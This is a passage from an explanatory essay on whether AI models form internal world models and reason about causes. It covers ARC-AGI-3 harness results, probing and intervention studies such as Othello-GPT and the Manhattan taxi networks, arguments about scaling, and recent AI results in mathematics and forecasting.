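| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had wrongly expected that models would need far more exploration than people even once they could finish the games. Astra was much more expensive than the human testers, however. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the testers cost about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

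In these games, Astra writes notes on rules, positions and plans in its own compact shorthand. "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that on turn 5 the player's character is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. In a game with parts that lengthen and shorten, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a three-step plan, where 8 and 10 are the colours of the parts. Other notes list the cell to click for each operation.

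Notes like these form a symbolic world model, which is a world model written as explicit rules, notes or code. Other models had written something similar, but the foundation found Astra's notes unusually precise. Astra used the shorthand without being asked. In the prompt published with the test, the model is told little more than that it is playing a game, should try to win, and will see its own reply again on the next turn.

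Astra went further when the foundation let it run code, using a harness from *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for predicting the patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. Opus 4.7 had made no such check in ka59, and it kept its false theory about clicking when it moved on to the second level.

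### Memory or reasoning?

The argument about harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI tried to find out why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

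OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in its own products, one to keep the model's reasoning and one to summarise long histories. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level using the official harness.

This casts some doubt on the foundation's interpretation of the spring replays. A model that loses its reasoning after every move might well keep reopening settled questions, as GPT-5.5 did. Forgetting is a poorer explanation for what Opus did in ka59, because Opus carried a false theory from one level to the next.

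The foundation had good reason to keep its harness simple, because a harness can contain its designers' solution to the problem. Researchers at Duke University built one with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that such tools do not carry over to unfamiliar games. The result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids well enough to play, so poor vision did not hold it back.

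In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) applied a similar criticism to Astra. Many reports, including one by her own outlet, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. She also pointed out that Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort (96.7%) than with the standard harness and maximum effort (62.7%).

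The first of these points is correct, but the headline goes too far. With the same standard harness and the same games, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so most of the rise came from the model. Keeping its reasoning did not bring Sol up to Astra's level either, since it still scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. Unlike the Duke harness, the adapter gives the model back only its own earlier thinking and adds nothing about how to play.

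The adapter does show how much depends on memory. Astra could evidently work out the rules of nearly every game, but with the standard harness it often lost what it had worked out. This may explain why the table shows Astra doing better with no reasoning effort than with low effort when it used the standard harness. Without private reasoning, perhaps it did its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness preserved. GPT-6 Astra's results on ACED-Repair, the test of finding hidden faults by experiment, also improved when it could see its whole history.

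The adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, because human testers remembered their reasoning without having to write it down. Note-taking can still count as part of intelligence, since deciding what to write down requires judging what will matter later. The foundation thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. If OpenAI's estimate is right, the standard score of 62.7% on the harder games is more than the average human tester would get on the easier ones.

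Models have since improved with the standard harness too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the foundation announced on 4 December. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 97.5%. Gemini's two scores are almost 48 points apart, so a low score with the standard harness is weak evidence that a model cannot work out the rules.

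### Smaller models that write programs

The foundation also runs a yearly competition for open systems that work offline on limited hardware. At the end of June 2026, the leading entry for ARC-AGI-3 was The Duck, by Tufa Labs. According to ARC Prize (2026), The Duck uses a language model with 27 billion parameters, small by current standards, and treats each game as a programming problem. The software turns the state of the game into Python variables. The model reasons, runs some code, makes a move, looks at the result and repeats these steps. The team found that the model played worse with hand-designed tools than with tools it improvised.

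The second- and third-place teams' models chose the next few moves from pictures of the board and kept a running memory of what they had learned, without writing code. This approach also worked, but writing code won again in December, when Tufa Labs took first place with 72.56%.

In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a competition entry in which explicit hypotheses also played a large part. His agents test an idea with a short series of moves, then record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. The network itself does not change during play. The best version scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many design and training choices together rather than any single one.

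In the competition's other track, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

Older leading models also did very well with a harness that required them to build an explicit model of the game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and plan inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the standard harness and 95% with this one. The researchers replayed any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the total. The public games are also the easiest to prepare for, and the foundation has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

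All these entries had designers who knew what kind of test was coming. Their scores show that modest models can learn unfamiliar rules when someone gives them a good method. Astra's scores are more relevant to general intelligence because it found a method on its own.

### Who was right?

The most obvious explanation is that scaling produced the ability. With the standard harness, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0.43% to 7.8% to 62.7% between spring and September, and nobody is known to have built in any concept of objects or causes. "Scaling" has to be understood broadly here, because OpenAI credits advances in pre-training, trial-and-error training and alignment, without saying how much each contributed. Astra may also have practised on similar games. The use of private games makes it unlikely that Astra had memorised solutions, but doesn't rule out earlier practice at exploring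 small grid worlds. Such practice would make its result weaker evidence of adapting to something new, although Astra would still have had to discover each game's rules for itself.

Marcus drew a different conclusion in his blog post "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra", which gleem and others discuss in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. He called the model impressive. He had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly creates and manipulates them.

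Marcus has a point about how the system reasons, since Astra kept track of the games with explicit symbols and rules, and weaker models improved greatly when a harness made them do the same. But he had also argued that machines would need a good deal of built-in structure to reason this way. Astra's case counts against that, because it invented its shorthand itself. Programs that use only symbols have achieved much less so far. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a program without any neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

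Marcus added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, and called this "THE key question". He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and the best performance in areas where a computer can check the answers. The foundation's description of the test gives him some support, because the games are deterministic (the same move in the same situation always has the same effect) and each has a fixed goal. Near-perfect scores on the games do not carry over to every unfamiliar system. On ACED-Repair, which also hides its rules but has measurements that vary from one unit to the next, GPT-6 Astra failed more often than it passed. The two tests differ in other ways too, so this variation may not be the reason.

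Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The foundation did not endorse this view in its analysis of Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication. It called the model a step change and agreed that it had passed the test of building causal world models without instructions, but repeated its statement from the games' launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, is meant to measure whether systems can come up with new ideas.

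The evidence for symbolic world models is incomplete for the runs that matter most, those that scored close to 100%. The foundation learned about Astra's shorthand from the notes the model carried forward, but in these runs the model could also draw on private reasoning that the foundation could not see. It is unclear from the notes whether that reasoning used the same rules and coordinates or worked in some other way.

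## Do networks represent the world internally or rely on shortcuts?

GPT-6 Astra's notes on its games show part of how it kept track of them. In most tests, researchers see only answers, and a model can reach a right answer by working out the situation or by following a surface cue. In *GPSBench* (2026), for example, models assumed that Toronto is north of Portland, Oregon, because Canada is north of the United States. Portland is actually further north, at 45.5° compared with 43.7°. The models' rule works for most pairs of Canadian and American cities, so a test of ordinary pairs would hardly reveal it. With the coordinates in the prompt, accuracy on questions of this kind rose from 70% to 100%.

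A program can even score highly with no knowledge of the situation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns fill up only near the end. Test scores alone therefore cannot settle premise 2, the claim that current systems lack causal and relational reasoning, and researchers also need to look inside the network.

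### Reading a network's activity and changing it

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, the network's internal activity, for every word or piece of a word. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from these numbers, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. Researchers fit the probe on examples where they know the fact, then test it on others. A linear probe only multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can do little calculation of its own. A nonlinear probe can do more, so it is harder to tell whether its success comes from the network or from the probe. To check, researchers usually fit the same probe to an untrained network and compare the scores.

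A probe shows only that the activity is associated with the fact. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activity so that it stands for a different fact, then check whether the network's output changes to match. This is an intervention, Pearl's do(X = x), with a part of the network as X. Researchers can also run the same case with and without the change, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

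### The board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied both methods to the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input represented each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, without indicating that there was a board, which squares were neighbours or that discs changed colour.

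On new games, the network's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that started with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

A nonlinear probe of Othello-GPT's internal activity classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then took 1,000 positions and changed the activity until the probe's output for one square changed. The network's predicted moves contained an average of 2.68 errors without the change and 0.12 with it, measured against the legal moves on the altered board. The method worked just as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, reducing the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Those positions could not have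 been in the training data, so memorised replies cannot explain the result.

Linear probes had done badly, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that those probes had been trained to identify discs as black or white, while the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. When the labels were changed to match, linear probes could easily read the board, and researchers could control the network's moves by simple addition and subtraction on its activity. A probe can therefore fail because researchers chose the wrong labels.

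In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. The result evidently does not depend on one small network, but Othello is a tiny world with exact rules.

### Places, dates and objects in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for similar maps in Llama-2 models, which were trained on ordinary text. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places through the models and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for the dates of historical figures, news headlines, and works of art and entertainment. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

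| What the probe predicts | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama-2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places around the world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year in which a historical figure died | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Gurnee and Tegmark considered the objection that the model might store only which country each place is in, and that the probe might learn where the countries are from the correct coordinates used to train it. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing would give an error of 50%. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 7% to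 16%. The probes tended to get the missing country's relative position right but its coordinates wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the map comes from the model rather than the probe.

A model can also know where Cairo is without being able to reason about space. Later studies tested models on new situations introduced in the prompt. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to the relative positions of objects. Shifting the activity along one of these directions changed the model's answer to match in 74.3% of cases, including all 200 that involved "above" or "below". *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that the distance between two internal states matches how different the resulting outputs are, even in new tasks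 learned from the prompt.

These experiments require access to a model's internal activity. Outsiders don't have that access to GPT-6 Astra or the leading Claude and Gemini models, so most of the published evidence comes from smaller or older models.

### Valid directions from an impossible map

The strongest evidence for shortcuts comes from a network that passed the usual tests. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example contained a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N NE E". The networks were not given the street map, which has 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks.

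Both networks nearly always chose a legal next turn, and linear probes could identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. The first network found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips. The researchers then ran two harder tests. They checked whether a network accepted the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, as it should when the destination is the same. They also forced the taxi to take random detours.

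| Training routes | Legal next turn | Same continuations (out of 1) | Valid rides, no detours | Detour chance 1% per turn | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes averaged about 40 symbols, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about one ride in three would include any detour. About one ride in three failed, which suggests that a single detour was often enough to make a ride fail.

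The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the routes generated by the random-walk network, the better of the two. The map had streets with impossible directions, such as one labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. Occasional errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the reconstruction was much closer to the real map.

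Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They could reliably read 99.6% of the intersections from its activity. They also tried to move the taxi on this map by subtracting the pattern for its current intersection and adding the pattern for another intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that leads to the destination from the new position. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it in only 8% of trials when the patterns came from random intersections.

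According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network fails because it loses track of which intersection it is at. Its patterns for thousands of intersections overlap. When a ride has already been long but is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens and another intersection's pattern can take over. The network then picks a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test used to draw the map. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on a hard detour test rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so either the repair was incomplete or losing track of the intersection is only part of why the network fails on detours.

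By contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of the intersections in the network trained on shortest routes, and it failed every ride in the hard detour test. Its smaller size doesn't explain the difference, because a third network, as large as the random-walk one but trained on slightly varied shortest routes, did almost as badly, with 17% of its intersections reliably readable.

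The training data seem to matter most. Random walks reach each intersection by many routes and leave it by every exit, while shortest routes skip most pointless turns. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. A network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, but one trained on championship games failed at once. This is a concern for systems that learn from human records, because people usually act with a purpose, so their records are more like championship games than random ones.

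### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts well can apply the underlying law to a new task. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the movements of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. If the network had been using Newton's law, it should have needed few examples to learn to predict the force. The researchers gave it the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the rest poorly.

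The researchers then trained the model on forces from thousands of systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions in each of five samples. The formula was different each time. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

In a small test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did poorly. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. However, the prompt did not label the numbers as forces, and much stronger models have appeared since.

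*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. The network began training with no information about which intervals were next to each other, and it never fully learned their order. Without accurate positions, it could not work out the distances that Newton's law requires.

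Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. A network given the last 100 positions apparently learned Kepler's model, because it encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less accurately (about 0.9). A network given only the last two positions apparently learned Newton's model, with an R² of 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

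The Keplerian network also made better long-range predictions, so training on prediction alone does not necessarily favour the deeper law. These results come from probes in a simplified setting where every sun has the same mass. They show that the information is present in the networks, but not that either network would pass the 2025 test of adapting to a new task.

### Partial models

The positive and negative results are compatible because a network can model part of its world accurately and handle the rest with rules that work only in common cases. Training a network to predict the next move rewards it for knowing which moves are legal, but many different positions allow the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves.

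Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the taxi network. Intersections with the same exits have similar patterns, so confusing two of them still produces a legal turn. A smaller network that they followed through training learned legal turns and the direction to the destination before it learned to tell individual intersections apart. Grouping by legal moves can therefore be a stage on the way to a fuller model, at least when the data are varied enough.

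The possibilities look alike in familiar conditions but predict different results after a distribution shift.

| What the network has learned | Expected result after a shift |
|---|---|
| The general law, with a reliable way to apply it | It keeps working wherever the law holds |
| A narrower model, such as Kepler's ellipses | It works until an assumption fails, for example when a second star pulls the planet off its ellipse |
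| Many local rules | It fails where no rule fits, often by giving the answer that is usually right, as with Toronto |
| An accurate map, with an unreliable sense of position | Errors increase in rare situations, and strengthening the position signal reduces them |

It can be hard to tell the last two apart from behaviour alone. The impossible street map was recovered from the network's behaviour, as world models are in the theorems about capable agents, and it was much worse than the map inside the network. So incoherent behaviour does not show that a network has no coherent model. This is consistent with the theorems, because they assume an agent that performs well on every goal up to a given length, which the taxi network did not.

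### Information that a network holds but does not use

A defender of current methods also cannot conclude from a successful probe that a network uses a world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, with a robot vacuum cleaner as the example. The robot's network uses a world model if it computes the robot's position on a floor plan from the camera image, then uses that position to control the motors. The model also must not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. This definition covers only the present state of the world and leaves the effects of actions for later work. Most of the probing results have the same limit, since a map of where things are does not predict what will happen next. The taxi network is an exception. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the pattern for an intersection and then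 a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of the streets.

A probe can extract some information even from an untrained network. A linear probe predicted the latitude of intersections from the taxi network's activity with an R² of 0.99, but it still reached 0.53 on a network of the same design with random connections. Beckmann and colleagues also note that they did not show that the taxi network uses these coordinates.

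An accurate probe can also pick out the wrong part of a model's activity. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tested this on the birth years of famous people in Llama-2-7B. Earlier work had already found a direction along which changing the activity changes the model's answers. Some accurate probes found other directions, and changing the activity along those had no effect on the answers, even though the model uses the birth-year information. A failed intervention therefore does not prove that the model ignores the information.

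In other cases, the model seems to have information that it fails to express. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) found that language models can encode the direction of cause and effect internally and still answer yes-or-no questions about it wrongly. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) describes a similar gap for geometric constraints in design drawings. Some failures on causal and spatial tests may therefore occur because models fail to use knowledge they have, not because they lack it. Critics can reply that reasoning means using what one knows, and that information a model cannot act on does not help it.

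*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) supports that reply. When the researchers defined new meanings and patterns in the prompt, open models often encoded them but had trouble using them, even in simple tasks. The best closed reasoning models of the time could not use such patterns reliably either, though nobody could check whether they had encoded them. GPT-6 Astra later learned the rules of almost every ARC-AGI-3 game from experience and used them to win, so evidently not all language models have this weakness in all settings.

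## Does scaling supply what the critics said was missing?

Scaling means improving a system by increasing its size, its data, its training computation or the computation it uses for each answer. Premise 3 is that scaling the current method will not supply the causal and relational reasoning that critics find missing. Defenders of scaling reply with four arguments, based on the history of AI, the recent record of forecasts, what it takes to predict text, and training by trial and error. These arguments support different conclusions, though people often treat them as one argument.

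### The bitter lesson

In March 2019, six months before the newspaper article by Marcus and Davis, a pioneer of reinforcement learning gave nearly the opposite advice in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton described a pattern that had recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but then progress stalls. Eventually a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes their program.

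Sutton's best-known example is chess. Many researchers had tried to encode how good players think, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. Sutton argues that search and learning win because they can keep making use of computation as it gets cheaper. He lists space and objects among the things designers should not build in, because their complexity is endless.

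The argument generalises from four fields. People who thought built-in human knowledge was essential have often been wrong, so the burden of proof is on anyone who says so again. However, the chess and Go programs had the exact rules of the game, so they could calculate the result of any move. In effect, their designers gave them a perfect world model, and nobody can write one for a kitchen or a hospital. The vision networks also used convolution, which applies the same detector everywhere in a picture. That is a built-in assumption about space, though a much smaller one than Marcus proposes.

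Sutton's bitter lesson is also not an argument for language models in particular. Sutton wanted systems that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a language model learns from text that records what people have discovered. He made this point about language models in a 2025 interview. LeCun's plan to learn from video fits the lesson at least as well as language models do.

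### Limits that kept falling

A simpler argument, from the trend, is that AI has repeatedly done what critics and forecasters said it could not do, or could not do soon. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little.

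| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes people | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
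| AI solves an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standard | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most, but one of the mistakes he identifies is that he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny. On the curve that scores were following, it was as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Five doublings take a score from 2% to 64%, so a model that fails almost every question may still be improving quickly rather than hitting a ceiling. Marcus also underestimated progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted much of what followed, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

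Some limits lasted only months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to learn from experience on EBR-bench, which has them play a complex board game repeatedly. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* later reported that two Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten games. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters and might be the wrong tool for the job. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he withdrew the claim that they might be the wrong tool and said that they had come close to human performance.

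Forecasters have not always been too cautious, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly good, including one of 40% for FrontierMath, where the actual score was 40.7%. Some bold predictions also failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts five forecasts as settled, and four of them missed, including the prediction that radiologists would become obsolete. Five forecasts are too few to weigh against Todd's sample, but they are of a different kind. Benchmark scores have risen faster than people expected, while whole occupations have often changed more slowly than predicted.

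Given the trend, the fact that models cannot do something today is very weak evidence that they never will. But the trend cannot rule out a ceiling, because a rising curve looks much the same shortly before it levels off. The answer also depends on which limits one counts. In 2024 LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that language models lacked four abilities or had them only in a primitive form: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. His claim about reasoning and planning is now out of date, at least in mathematics and games. Memory now depends heavily on the harness, the software around the model. But he also said that no model could learn to fill a dishwasher as a ten-year-old can, and every model still failed at that task in the simulated robot tests of late 2026.

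### The last word of a detective story

Another defence of scaling holds that predicting text well enough requires modelling what the text is about. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has illustrated this with a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to reveal the murderer, and the next word to predict is the murderer's name. Predicting it reliably requires having followed the plot, the motives and who was where at the time.

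The example is good, but working out who the murderer is improves text prediction very little. With five equally likely suspects, knowing the murderer saves log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, on one word. Spread over a novel of 100,000 words, this is about 0.00002 bits per word. A network would gain far more by learning grammar, or by learning that detectives in novels rarely accuse the obvious suspect. Once it has learned these easier patterns, though, its remaining gains come from harder things such as working out the plot. This is the best reason to expect larger networks trained on more text to learn more about the world, not merely more phrases.

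The argument shows that a system that predicted every such name as well as the clues allow would have to carry the relevant information in some form. It does not show how close a real network comes to predicting that well, or whether the network relies on shortcuts. The taxi network trained on shortest routes almost always predicted a legal turn, but it often failed after a single detour.

Lex Fridman made a version of this argument when he interviewed LeCun. He suggested that a model producing one word at a time could still yield something profound if its picture of the world were sophisticated enough. LeCun agreed that prediction can probably build a world model, but disagreed about the data. He thought that predicting words most probably cannot build one, because language carries too little information.

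### Trial and error

Training by trial and error does not depend on what text contains. Each attempt can supply information about what an action does, and by Pearl's theorem, observation alone cannot guarantee that information.

Having a model attempt problems also gets around the limited supply of text. LeCun says that 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the public text on the internet. If so, developers cannot collect ten times as much, and a method that used only text would soon run short of examples. A model that attempts problems produces new examples for as long as someone pays for the computation.

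But this works only where attempts are easy to make and their results are easy to check, as with proofs and programs but not with new drugs. The argument therefore shows that the causal hierarchy theorem puts no ceiling on models in areas where they can experiment. To extend the argument to other areas, a defender must also claim that skills learned through easy experiments carry over.

### What mathematics shows

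The most striking results are in mathematics. Williams (2026) describes six months of them in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

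Almost nobody had expected it so soon. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, had given a 10% chance that a person or an AI would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and several independent checkers have confirmed it. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge directed the work, moving it from an easier setting to another that offered a chance of combining two ideas, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Nobody can yet read the proof as ordinary mathematics. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It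 Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", passed 250,000 pages.

Claude could not have copied the proof from its training text, because no proof had been published. This makes it very hard to maintain that language models only rearrange what they have read, or that they cannot get beyond their training examples. The proof is also evidence against one reading of premise 1. LeCun told Fridman that most of our knowledge comes from interacting with the physical world. If abstract reasoning had to rest on physical understanding, a system that cannot load a dishwasher should have been useless for research in number theory.

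The proof has much less bearing on causal reasoning. In mathematics everything follows from stated assumptions, so there are no hidden facts to discover by experiment. Even a mathematician who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could not tell from the two hospitals' identical tables which one should stop prescribing its drug. The checker also rejects each false step as it occurs, so small errors do not add up as they did in the long puzzles.

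### Software and world events

Software repair is better evidence of whether models can reason about causes. To repair a program, a model has to find out which part produces the wrong result, change it and see what happens. SWE-Bench tests this with real faults from public software projects, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, about as high as the benchmark can reliably measure. But causes are unusually easy to investigate in software. A program usually does the same thing every time, often produces error messages, and can be restored after a failed change. In ACED-Repair, where measurements varied and the model had only 15 experiments, the best model failed more often than it succeeded.

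Forecasting world events is a test without these advantages. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters. On a scale where 0 means equally good and negative scores mean the professionals did better, the programs scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −0.26 in the summer of 2026. The remaining difference is too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the professionals beat every individual program.

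So the ability to reason about uncertain events is not confined to mathematics and code. Forecasting is still mostly on Pearl's first level, since one can predict an election well from polls without knowing what would change the result. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists as an open question whether AI can make conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Even good conditional forecasts could mislead, because a weakening economy might make both a Democratic win and a crash more likely. Crashes would then tend to follow Democratic wins without the wins causing them. Severity of illness had the same effect on the first hospital's records.

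Everyday work is harder to score. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from their own research organisation, such as designing graphics and planning projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The two best models scored 65% on average. In an earlier attempt, AI had failed every task a colleague tried to hand over. The tasks differed, but the change suggests that progress extends to work that no automatic checker can grade.

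### How much does a child see?

LeCun's main reply to all this is that text holds too little information. He supports this with a calculation whose figures have changed a good deal since he gave it to Fridman in 2024. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports a recent version. One terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes.

| | 2024 interview | November 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Text for training a language model | 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each = 20 TB | 20 to 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes each = 60 to 90 TB |
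| What a child has seen by the age of four | 16,000 waking hours at 20 MB per second = 1,150 TB | 16,000 waking hours at 2 MB per second = 115 TB |
| Child's data compared with the model's | 58 times as much | 1.3 to 1.9 times as much |

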